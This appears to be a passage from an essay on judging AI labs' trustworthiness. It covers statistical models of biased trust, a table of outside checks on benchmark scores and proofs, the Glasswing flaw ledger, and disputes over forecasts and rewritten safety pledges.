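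The division causes the damage. For example, a source could have an accuracy of 0.5 and a bias of 0.5, while each reader has a bias of 0.2 in either direction or no bias.

| Accuracy of the reader's own reasoning | Trust if the reader leans the source's way | Trust if the reader has no bias | Trust if the reader leans the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
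| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

In the bottom row, one reader thinks the source perfect and another thinks it worthless, although the bias that causes this difference accounts for only 4% of the variation in either reader's reasoning. A reader with an accuracy of 0.2 expects even a perfect source to agree with them at a correlation of only 0.2. The source in the table reaches exactly 0.2 with the like-minded reader, half from accuracy and half from shared bias, so it looks perfect to that reader. The numbers match a case that Gentzkow and colleagues simulate, in which a biased reader's trust approaches 1 and an unbiased reader's approaches 0.5.

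A source with no accuracy at all can be trusted just as much. If it always repeats the favoured position, its agreement with the like-minded reader is again 0.2, and that reader trusts it completely. The same reader places a trust of 0.9 in a neutral source with an accuracy of 0.9.

The problem gets worse when readers are also unsure how well they reason. They then tend to overrate their own accuracy, because they have no other way to explain why so much of what they see fits what they think. In the economists' example, a reader whose accuracy and bias are both 0.2 comes to estimate their own accuracy at 0.28, and trusts even a perfect neutral source at only 0.71.

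Reading widely may not reduce disagreement, because readers can weight a mixed set of sources so that the blend has their own slant. In the model, it helps in some cases and not in others. Suppose there are three highly informative sources, one neutral and two with biases of 0.5 in opposite directions. If readers' bias is a fifth of their accuracy, those who follow only their favourite source all choose the neutral one and agree completely, while those who read all three disagree a little. If the ratio is two fifths, reading all three cuts disagreement by almost half compared with following only a favourite.

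The paper's argument implies that if people overlook bias in other people's reasoning as well as their own, they can't explain why someone else keeps reaching different conclusions, so they infer an ulterior motive. Deferrers and skeptics do accuse each other of being beholden to the industry or gripped by a doomsday story, and overlooking bias could be one reason sincere people make these accusations.

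A milder version of the effect doesn't require bias. *Optimal Echo Chambers* (Martinez and Tenev, 2020) models a reader who doesn't know which sources are accurate and rationally gives more credence to reports close to what they already expected. Suppose half of all sources typically miss by one unit and half by three, and the reader's own expectation is off by about one. A report that matches the expectation exactly has a 69% chance of coming from an accurate source, compared with 27% for a report three units away. Outsiders who expected only a small speed-up from AI therefore had some reason to doubt lab staff who reported a large one, even though METR's findings later favoured the staff.

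### What would bring the readers together

Readers still can't interpret a record however they like. The strict reader's percentages have to add up to 100, so someone who treats a 70% record as a bad sign must treat some other record as a good one. In the table of the two readers, the strict reader sees a 20% chance of ending at 13%, a 40% chance of ending at 25% and a 40% chance of ending at 94%, which averages to the starting 50%. A skeptic who would count 40% as proof of bad faith, 70% as typical corporate behaviour and 95% as suspiciously good has no consistent set of percentages. Readers also have to set their percentages before they see the record, and deciding afterwards what 70% means isn't what Acemoglu and colleagues describe.

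People can still reach agreement if they rule out the same possibilities. If two people are sure that trustworthy labs keep at least 75% of their claims and untrustworthy ones at most 25%, they will end up agreeing, even if they disagree about everything within those ranges. Their ranges don't have to be identical, but differences can lead them to opposite conclusions. Suppose one of them thinks instead that an untrustworthy lab would keep at most one claim in a thousand. If the lab keeps 20%, that person becomes certain that it is trustworthy, while the other becomes certain that it isn't. The first person finds 20% less surprising from a lab expected to keep 75% than from one expected to keep almost none.

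The case for lasting division is even weaker when readers judge a source by their own reasoning, because that reasoning has to be biased for the division to last. Gentzkow and colleagues find that an unbiased reader's trust converges on a source's true accuracy, however noisy the reader's reasoning is. A reader whose own accuracy is 0.2 needs roughly 2,500 reports to estimate the source's accuracy to within about 0.1, while a reader whose accuracy is 0.5 needs 400. The paper's results for biased readers still hold when those readers allow for a small bias. To correct their trust, they would have to allow for about as much bias as they have and also judge the source's slant correctly.

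Outside checks work better than introspection. If someone reruns a lab's benchmark and publishes the score, readers can compare the claim with the result instead of with their own hunches. In the formula, the yardstick then has an accuracy near 1 and a bias near 0, so the second term vanishes and everyone's trust equals the source's true accuracy. For any claim that outsiders can test, this removes the mechanism that Gentzkow and colleagues describe.

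This works only for readers who accept the check. The same paper shows that people with no check they trust in advance learn nothing about their sources, because they can never rule out that a given source is always right, always wrong or unrelated to the truth. A skeptic who thinks METR is too close to the labs therefore cannot use its reports to find out whether the labs are reliable. Two people who trust the same check will come to the same view of the lab, but if the check is biased, they will share the same wrong view.

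It also matters whether people look at the checks themselves or only at how others react to them. Huang (2024), in *Learning About Informativeness*, studies people who act one after another, each seeing a private signal and everyone's earlier actions. The signals may be informative or pure noise. An observer who could see the signals would eventually learn which, but one who sees only the actions may never learn, because people copy those before them and a consensus can form on noise. This again depends on the tails of the signal distribution. If useless signals are often extreme, people keep departing from the consensus, which reveals that the signals are noise. If they are rarely extreme, the consensus lasts and the observer can't tell it from a well-founded one. Public trust or distrust of a lab is therefore much weaker evidence than a list of its claims and their outcomes.

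But the lenient and strict readers already had that list and agreed on every item in it. Outside checks don't bring them closer, because they disagree about what a 70% record means. They could narrow the gap by finding evidence where they agree on what honest and dishonest labs would do, such as how a lab behaves when it discovers its own mistakes. A different record could also narrow it. In the table, the two readers finish within seven points of each other if the lab kept 95% of its claims, or only 40%.

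## Results that outsiders have checked, and how they came out

The records in the last two sections were invented. Real ones are shorter and messier, and a handful of groups do many of the checks. Epoch AI, a research group, reruns benchmarks on models that labs have released. ARC Prize, a nonprofit, runs new models on its own series of reasoning tests, ARC-AGI, and published one such run as *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In mathematics, much of the checking is done by Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or earlier steps.

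Specialists examine claims about security. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, reviewed some of Anthropic's work in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws, has published posts about Anthropic's search for such flaws, including *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

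The ten claims below were all specific enough for someone outside the lab to test.

| Claim | Date | Who checked it | Outcome | Reason for any gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 65% on GPQA Diamond, a hard science exam | October 2024 | Epoch AI | 55% | Probably different test settings |
| OpenAI: o3 scores over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | December 2024 | Epoch AI | About 10% for the released model | OpenAI had used a version with more computing power |
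| Meta: Llama 4 Maverick ranks near the top of the LM Arena leaderboard | April 2025 | LM Arena | The released version ranked far lower | Meta had entered a version tuned for chat |
| OpenAI executive: GPT-5 solved ten open Erdős problems | October 2025 | Thomas Bloom, who lists the problems | False | The solutions were already in the literature |
| OpenAI: ten new results in mathematics and computer science | August 2026 | Lean | Correct | None |
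| Anthropic: a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | September 2026 | Lean, Kevin Buzzard | Correct | None |
| OpenAI: the Navier-Stokes equations for fluids can "blow up" | September 2026 | Lean | Correct | The published result was narrower than the announcement |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | 2026 | ARC Prize | 99.9% on one setup, 62.7% on the standard one | The first setup keeps the model's hidden reasoning between steps |
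| Anthropic: 94.2% of the software flaws that outside firms reviewed are real | November 2026 | Six firms working with Anthropic, then VulnCheck | The figure matches Anthropic's ledger | It covers a sixth of the findings and counts duplicates as real |
| Anthropic: a faster quantum attack on some lattice cryptography | November 2026 | CIRG | Correct | None |

One of the ten results was false. In four, the score was real but came from a version or setup that favoured the lab. The other five were correct, though two covered less than a reader might assume.

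### Proofs

Some of OpenAI's best results are in mathematics, but it has also made a false claim in that field. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at the company, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős and made progress on 11 more. The mathematician Thomas Bloom found that the model had only located solutions that were already published. He called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *OpenAI Just Solved a Problem That Stumped Mathematicians for 80 Years*. Nothing in that account suggests that Weil knew the claim was wrong, so the episode is clearer evidence of carelessness than of dishonesty at OpenAI.

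OpenAI was more careful the next time. In May 2026 it announced that an internal model had solved an Erdős problem from 1946, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and asked mathematicians for comments. One of them, Timothy Gowers of Cambridge, wrote that no earlier AI proof had come close to the standard of a top journal. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto gave a similarly strong verdict in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*.

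By August OpenAI was publishing Lean files along with its proofs. The ten results in its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* include a disproof of a longstanding conjecture about groups and new limits on how densely spheres can pack. Anyone can rerun the Lean check, including with an independent checker. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a file in the release lists the exact formal statement of each main result, so a mathematician can check whether OpenAI proved what it announced by reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

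Someone still has to read those twelve. As SiliconANGLE noted in its August story on the results, Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind, or whether the result matters. It also can't check whether a result is new, and Weil's claim failed on that point.

Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, and Anthropic did not claim that its proof was new. Anthropic wrote the whole argument in a form that a computer could check, which it says took 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same job, confirmed that the result rests on "no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics". The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he also said the result tells us nothing about mathematics. Buzzard attributed the claim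 that the work took 11 days to Anthropic's researchers. Lean can confirm the proof, but not how long the work took or how much people helped.

Within days of Anthropic's announcement, the security firm Trail of Bits showed that a bug in Lean let a short, bogus proof of the same theorem pass. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports that the bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and the developers have since fixed it. This doesn't cast much doubt on Anthropic's proof, because exploiting the bug took deliberate effort, but it is a good reason to run important proofs through a second checker.

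Outsiders sometimes have to wait for the material they need to check a result. OpenAI announced its result on the Navier-Stokes equations on September 8, and Quanta Magazine reported that 10,000 AI agents had produced it, running on a model the public can't use. At the time of the press call, nobody outside the company had seen the proof. OpenAI later released a paper and the Lean files, which narrowed the claim in ways the announcement had not, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. The company said it would not claim the $1 million prize for the problem.

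### Benchmark scores

Benchmark scores are harder to judge than proofs, because the same model can get very different scores on the same test. ARC-AGI-3, for example, puts a model into small games without telling it the rules, and ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on it with two setups. The standard setup is the same for every company's model, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other setup, the provider adapter, uses OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations, including one that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests.

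ARC Prize also varied the model's reasoning effort. Its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard setup and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. The opening of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the highest of these twelve scores without naming the setup. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it, and Faisal (2026) reported both results in *ARC Prize 2026*.

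Both numbers are correct. ARC Prize explains that the standard setup is for comparing models on equal terms, while the adapter shows how well a model does with the tools its maker built for it. The adapter score is probably more useful to someone who wants to use GPT-6 Astra, while the standard score is the relevant one for judging whether OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic.

The case of o3 is less favourable to OpenAI. When the company announced the model in December 2024, its research chief, Mark Chen, said that "in aggressive test-time compute settings" o3 could get over 25% on FrontierMath, while no other model on the market reached 2%. Epoch AI tested the version that OpenAI released the following spring and got about 10%. BusinessGhana called the 25% figure a likely upper bound. Chen's qualification was accurate, but few listeners could have known that it accounted for a difference of about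 15 points.

Meta's case was worse, because the model on the leaderboard was not the one people could download. LM Arena ranks chatbots by asking people which of two answers they prefer, so tuning a model's tone can raise its rank. *If the Benchmark Model Is Different, the Benchmark Is Lying* (2026) calls this kind of thing "benchmark theater" but allows that it may not be fraud in the strictest sense. On GPQA Diamond, though, Epoch AI measured the released Llama 4 Maverick model at 67%, which is within the margin of error of the 69.8% Meta reported.

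Often nobody can establish why an outside result differs from a lab's. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65%, but Epoch AI ran it 16 times and got 55%, give or take three points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to test settings but can't say which ones, because people who publish scores often leave out the exact prompt.

Small choices in how a test is run can account for gaps of this size. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing bugs in real software, changing only the program that lets the model read files and run commands moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Epoch AI also got averages from 74% to 80% for one model on GPQA Diamond by changing the prompt and the randomness of the answers, though the test has only 198 questions, so that spread could be chance. A lab that tried several prompts and published its best result could gain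 about three points over the middle of that range without reporting a false number.

A score can also be accurate and still be misleading. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores after finding signs that the models it examined had seen some of the test's problems and solutions in training. It concluded that gains on the test no longer reflected real gains in ability. An outsider who reran the test would have got the same inflated score.

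### Software flaws and codes

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. The company said it had already found thousands of serious ones. Outsiders can follow only the open-source part, through a public ledger. By November 2, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, according to Anthropic (2026). Six security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%). Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 629.

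VulnCheck called the results a staggering failure because the ledger marked only 217 of the 37,966 findings as fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two sets of figures and found that the individual numbers in VulnCheck's post were right. The 217 are ledger entries with the status "fixed", while the other figure, 629, also includes patches whose authors never replied to Anthropic's report. Dividing 217 by all 37,966 candidates gives a fix rate of 0.6%, and dividing 629 by the flaws Anthropic has reported gives 12%. The second rate is fairer because nobody can patch a flaw they haven't heard about.

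VulnCheck also thinks the 94.2% rate is implausibly high, given how many findings Anthropic has since withdrawn or marked as duplicates. However, Anthropic's published definition counts duplicates as real, along with flaws that maintainers decline to fix. The rate covers only 17% of the candidates. According to VulnCheck, the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports. Those reports may not have gone through the outside review, though, because Anthropic sends some projects unreviewed findings at their request.

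The seriousness of the flaws is also disputed. VulnCheck cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws critical or high, but maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. If half of the 6,009 confirmed flaws were serious, there would still be about 3,000, so Anthropic's claim of thousands looks right on the later count even if Claude's ratings are inflated.

Both sides in this dispute have an interest in its outcome, since Anthropic chose the six firms and VulnCheck's post ends by advertising its own products. Anthropic did correct three of its totals. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) discloses that they fell in November because many of the flaws the company had reported turned out to be duplicates of its other findings.

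Outsiders have found little to correct in the cryptography results. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and said the attack affected no system in use. Anthropic estimated that the attack cut the work needed to break the smallest version from 2^64 steps to 2^38. The Hacker News (2026) noted that the larger versions were still impractical to attack.

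The November result concerned module lattices, the mathematical structures behind several new US encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic sent it to members of CIRG two weeks before publishing. CIRG agreed that the attack was a real advance in theory, because the work needed to break such systems would grow much more slowly than expected if designers strengthened them by making the blocks larger. The standards instead get stronger by adding more blocks of a fixed size. Against the smallest version, the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. A cryptography specialist at Trail of Bits also concluded that the attack doesn't break the standards (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*). *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told the press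 the same thing.

Outsiders could not check one part of the November release, Anthropic's statement that it had found no improved attack on unstructured lattices, a more conservative design. CIRG counted this as part of the evidence that such systems are safe, but its value depends on how hard Anthropic looked. The panel asked labs to publish what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each.

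### Averages over many scores

Ten cases chosen for being well documented can't show how often labs' scores hold up. Two systematic comparisons are better evidence, but they disagree. Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the GPQA Diamond score it had measured with the published one. It found no significant difference for any of them and concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

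The test could have missed a modest bias, however. Each of Epoch AI's scores has a standard error of two to three points, so a lab's score would have had to be off by about five points for the difference to be significant. One of the eight published scores came from a third party. Six of the other seven were higher than Epoch AI's, and the seven averaged 1.1 points higher. Allowing for sampling error, that is consistent with a true bias of about −1 to +3 points.

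SPAR Research's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) compared 194 pairs of scores across 15 benchmarks, each pairing a developer's own score with an independent one for the same model and benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.5 to 6.6. The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese labs.

The average gap of 5.0 points calls for some caution. A language model did much of the matching, and the project's own audit listed 27 problems with the method, including a bias in which versions of a model it compared. SPAR Research's *How We Built This* also presents a pair of scores 0.2 points apart as typical, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 5.0, though a few very large gaps may have raised the average. The rest of the difference from Epoch AI's result may come from the choice of test. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice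 exam that is simple to run, while SPAR Research's set covers many more benchmarks, some of which are probably much more sensitive to setup.

Labs' published scores are still informative. LLM Stats' *Coding claims vs hard evidence* compared developers' coding scores with independent evidence for 49 models and found a correlation of 0.79, so models that score well in their developers' reports usually do well when others assess them. Subtracting a few points from every published score would be roughly right on average, though for a test like ARC-AGI-3 the correction could be 37 points or nothing.

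Most scores have no independent score to compare them with. SPAR Research covered 447 models and 291 benchmarks, which make about 130,000 possible combinations. Nobody has tested most of these, and SPAR could compare reported and independent scores for 194. *The novelty exposed* (2026) found that only eight of 40 technical reports on open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) included any third-party evaluation. In 22, the developers had copied some or all of rival models' scores from other reports, possibly from tests under different conditions. Independent checks also arrive weeks or months after a release, according to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026), by which time many people have made up their minds.

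### How much evidence this is

Ten scores from one testing setup counted earlier as about one claim, but results that a lab publishes together can also be only partly linked. Suppose that every pair of claims in a batch of n has a correlation of ρ, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they always share the same fate. The share of them that holds up then tells an outsider about as much as

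n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent claims would. Statisticians call this the effective sample size. For thirty claims and a correlation of 0.3 it is 30/9.7, or about 3. Adding claims to the batch hardly helps, because the figure can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 3.3 here.

The 0.3 is a guess, and nobody seems to have measured it for labs' claims. The nearest figures are from Epoch AI, which found that models' rankings on one benchmark have a median correlation of 0.68 with their rankings on benchmarks of a different kind, and 0.79 with those of the same kind. A second benchmark therefore adds less information about a model's ability than it seems to, but these correlations don't measure how often two published scores are both wrong.

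The skeptic who starts out 10% confident in a lab needs about 23 independent claims to become 95% confident. If each release has thirty claims, and claims within a release have a correlation of 0.3, the skeptic needs eight releases, or 240 claims. Releases from the same lab probably also share some errors. If claims from different releases had a correlation of only 0.05, those 240 claims would be equivalent to about 12 independent ones.

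The ten cases in the table come from separate announcements, which helps, but they involve only three companies. Five are OpenAI's, four are Anthropic's and one is Meta's, with none from Google DeepMind. OpenAI's five cases are too few to overcome a disagreement about how to score two of them. Under the earlier assumption that a trustworthy lab keeps 90% of its claims and an untrustworthy one 60%, someone who starts at even odds and counts only the Erdős claim as broken ends up 56% confident that OpenAI is trustworthy. Someone who also counts the o3 and ARC-AGI-3 scores as broken ends up at 3%.

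Even the 56% is too high. Two of the four kept claims are proofs that Lean has checked, and any lab, honest or not, would wait for Lean to accept a proof before announcing it. If a trustworthy lab's checked proofs hold up 99.9% of the time and an untrustworthy lab's 99%, each proof multiplies the odds that the lab is trustworthy by 1.009 instead of 1.5. Without those two proofs, the more generous reader's estimate drops to 36%. The proofs are excellent evidence about mathematics and about what the models can do, but almost no evidence about whether the company's word can be trusted.

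Labs also decide which results to publish. The Chinese lab DeepSeek put its V4 model about two months behind the best American models on tests it had picked itself. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, used tests it had fixed in advance and found a lag of eight months. Live in the Future describes this as a fourfold inflation, but DeepSeek's choice of which scores to publish could account for the difference even if every published score is accurate.

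Reporters and bloggers write about scores that turn out to be wrong much more often than about scores that someone reproduced, so a list drawn from the news will contain too many failures. Labs have the opposite bias, towards their successes, so the five correct results in ten are not an estimate of how often labs are right.

Anthropic's ledger deals with part of this problem. For each flaw that it has reported or plans to report, the company publishes a hash, a short code that anyone can later check against the full details. It never removes a hash, even when it withdraws the finding, so outsiders can count the failures as well, which is how VulnCheck could report 419 withdrawals. When a lab runs a new model on thirty benchmarks and announces only the best twenty, outsiders have no such record of the other ten.

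## Disputes over whether a forecast or promise was broken

To settle whether a forecast or promise was broken, someone has to decide what the words meant and whether events matched them. That person is often the one who made the claim. Outsiders can settle most arguments about a test score or a proof by rerunning the test or checking the proof, but they can't rerun a forecast or a promise.

### Ninety percent of the code

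On March 10, 2025, Dario Amodei spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, which published the transcript as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). Asked about jobs, he said he thought a world where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" was "three to six months" away. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it.

Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code was due to come true between June and September 2025. In September he said Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. In October he told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that some people thought the prediction was wrong, but that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. Benioff asked if he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic. Amodei answered that this held "on many teams" but "not uniformly". Much of the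 press coverage left out that qualification, as did the MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East headline *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*.

Ryan Greenblatt graded the forecast that month in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, using Amodei's public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic's staff. He estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines merged into Anthropic's shared code. Whether the forecast came true depends on what "the code" covers.

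| What "the code" covers | AI's share in autumn 2025 | Was the forecast right? |
|---|---|---|
| All code everywhere | About 40%, or 20% to 25% of code in production | No |
| Lines merged at Anthropic | About 50% | No |
| Lines merged by the Anthropic teams that relied most on AI | About 90% | Yes, for a minority of teams |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that ran once | Probably nearer 90% than 50% | Possibly |

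The first row is rough because it relies on estimates from industry surveys. The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to grade the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Claude used those estimates to give him an F. Amodei was answering a question about jobs in general, so the row's industry-wide reading of his forecast is arguably the natural one. Greenblatt chose a more generous reading, counting only lines merged at Anthropic, and still judged the forecast false.

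Amodei's forecast looked much better a year after he made it. In January, Fortune (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool, and a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, who both said that AI now wrote all their code. In Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a technology blogger who had saved the forecast to mock it concluded that 90% might well be right for the lines of code generated that day. He still thought Amodei had made it sound too simple, because AI was mostly writing programs that nobody would otherwise have written.

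Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, gave the first careful number. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, and the company thought this was an undercount. A footnote explains that Anthropic leaders' figure of 90% or more also covers scripts and experimental code, a distinction Greenblatt had drawn eight months earlier.

Greenblatt had guessed that reaching 90% would take nine to 15 months. Measured by merged lines, Claude's share was close to 90% after 14 months, so Amodei's timeline was off by a factor of two or more. But before February 2025 Claude's share had been in the low single digits, and a skeptic who expected it to stay there would have been much further off than Amodei.

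A track record should list the forecast, which came true late, separately from Amodei's statement that it was already "absolutely true". That statement was false as he first put it, and he only partly corrected it. It bothered Greenblatt more than the late forecast did, and it is the one that bears on honesty.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, Sam Altman said on a livestream that "we think it is plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached the first goal. In the same post, it defined a research intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some tasks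 that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, measured it and graded it. The original wording also made failure hard to show, because an intern by September could have been plausible even if none had appeared.

Most of OpenAI's evidence concerns how much its researchers use AI agents:

- By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. A researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000.
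- Agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June they had run for less time in total than people worked.
- Researchers ran more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.
- Researchers posted fewer questions in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for technical help.

OpenAI's 3.1 figure measures how long agents ran, and an agent can run all day and produce nothing useful. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, misread it as three days of research output for every human day. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, warned against reading it as three extra researchers.

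The definition is about completing tasks, which none of these figures measures. OpenAI reported that agents' success rates had generally risen from January to July, but that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours in the last six months had needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged success, and only for tasks with a known outcome. OpenAI also noted that its available computing power had grown, which could explain some of the extra experiments, and that overall progress would probably not keep pace with such numbers. Agents still did very little high-level planning.

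The claim is probably still true. The definition allows for human direction, and Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, had already told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human intern for most tasks. But the claim provides almost no evidence about OpenAI's trustworthiness, because a company that publishes its standard and its result together will nearly always pass, whether or not it is honest.

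### Powerful AI by early 2027

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Amodei's earlier essay *Machines of Loving Grace* also describes them as able to do anything a person can do remotely on a computer, work alone for weeks, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

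Amodei described much the same thing at the Council on Foreign Relations that month, but there he expected it in "two years, three years, maybe four years", or between 2027 and 2029, with 70% or 80% confidence. Someone who grades the letter to the White House will give a verdict in 2027, but someone who grades the talk can wait until 2029.

Greenblatt tried to turn the letter's forecast into something a stranger could check. In November 2025, Redwood Research published his three tests for powerful AI. It should be able to do virtually all AI research and development without human help, and do the same for the remote scientific work of any one company in most fields and for the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. If AI obviously could do none of these by the start of July 2027, the forecast would be false. He gave it about a 6% chance of coming true.

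He also worked backwards from March 2027 to what should happen before then if Anthropic was right. Its research engineers should be working 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost three times as fast by June and about five times as fast by September. By December, AI should have taken over research engineering almost entirely.

AI has progressed faster than Greenblatt expected, which helps Anthropic's case. He argued mainly from the trend in the length of software tasks that AI can finish with a 50% success rate, which pointed to 16 hours by the end of 2026. According to Anthropic, METR measured "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview by June. The staff surveys, which showed a fourfold gain in spring and a twelvefold gain in October, are also ahead of his milestones, although Anthropic thought the true spring figure was somewhat lower. The December milestone looks harder to meet, since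 in September agents at OpenAI still needed frequent help with tasks that took less than a day.

Anthropic's dates have moved as well. In January 2026 Axios quoted an essay in which Amodei imagined a "country of geniuses" appearing in about 2027 and wrote that AI might surpass everyone in one to two years. In June, Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wrote that powerful AI was likely if progress continued "for only a year or two longer", which points to mid-2027 to mid-2028. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark forecast a different milestone, putting the chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at over 60% (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). In September Amodei hoped that a slowdown would provide "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities, but he gave no date for those (PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to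 give safety measures time*, 2026).

Someone who defers to the labs can call this sensible updating, while a skeptic can say that Anthropic let the deadline slip by a year without admitting it. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that progress had gone about as he expected, give or take "a year or two here and there". That margin is reasonable for a decade of progress, but the forecast he made in March 2025 covered only about that long, so it could hardly fail if he allowed himself the same margin.

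Progress has also been uneven enough to support either verdict. *Machines of Loving Grace* predicted that powerful AI would prove unsolved theorems, and AI now does that regularly. In July 2027, generous judges will cite AI's work in mathematics and code as evidence that the forecast was met, while strict ones will cite all the office work that people still do.

### Promises that the lab rewrote

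At the same talk Amodei said that Anthropic's commitments had "held up pretty well" so far, and compared them favourably with other companies'. His examples included the Responsible Scaling Policy, under which Anthropic has to add protections as its models become more dangerous. When Anthropic announced the policy in September 2023, it said the rules "implicitly" required it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with a third version, which separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises to pause alone whenever its safeguards fall short. It argued that pausing while less careful rivals carried on would not make anyone safer.

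Whether Anthropic broke its promise to pause depends on which version of its policy it is judged by. It changed the policy openly and by its own procedure, so it complied if the standard is whichever version was in force at the time. Judged by the 2023 version, it dropped the promise as competition was making it harder to keep, and a promise to pause matters mostly when pausing is hard. The fairest way to record the promise is probably as "withdrawn", with the date and the reason, rather than as "kept" or "broken".

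In June 2026 Anthropic made a new offer, saying that if there were systems for checking that other leading developers had really slowed down, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" as well. Anthropic cannot break this promise until someone builds those systems. In November ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted METR's finding that the company was moving twice as fast with Amodei's calls for restraint. By then Anthropic was no longer promising to stop alone, though many readers will see hypocrisy in the contrast.

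OpenAI's best-known disputed pledge dates from July 2023, when it set up a team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing people familiar with the team's work, reported that it had never received close to 20%.

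OpenAI probably broke its 20% compute pledge in spirit, but it never published a schedule. The 20% could have meant 5% of the 2023 total each year, or almost nothing until the final year, and the four years don't end until July 2027. A fifth of the compute OpenAI had in 2023 is also a small part of what it has now, so it could claim to have kept the pledge by counting safety work done elsewhere in the company.

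Companies have also made voluntary commitments to governments. In July 2023 Google and six other companies promised the White House that they would publish safety reports for all significant new public releases. In March 2025 Google opened its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public and published the report weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Anyone can check whether a document appeared on time, but this promise still left room for argument, because Elon Musk's company xAI met the deadline with a draft that covered only future models.

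In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments over Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google replied that it was fulfilling them. Governments had not set up a body that could rule on the dispute, so each side kept its own view.

### What OpenAI paused

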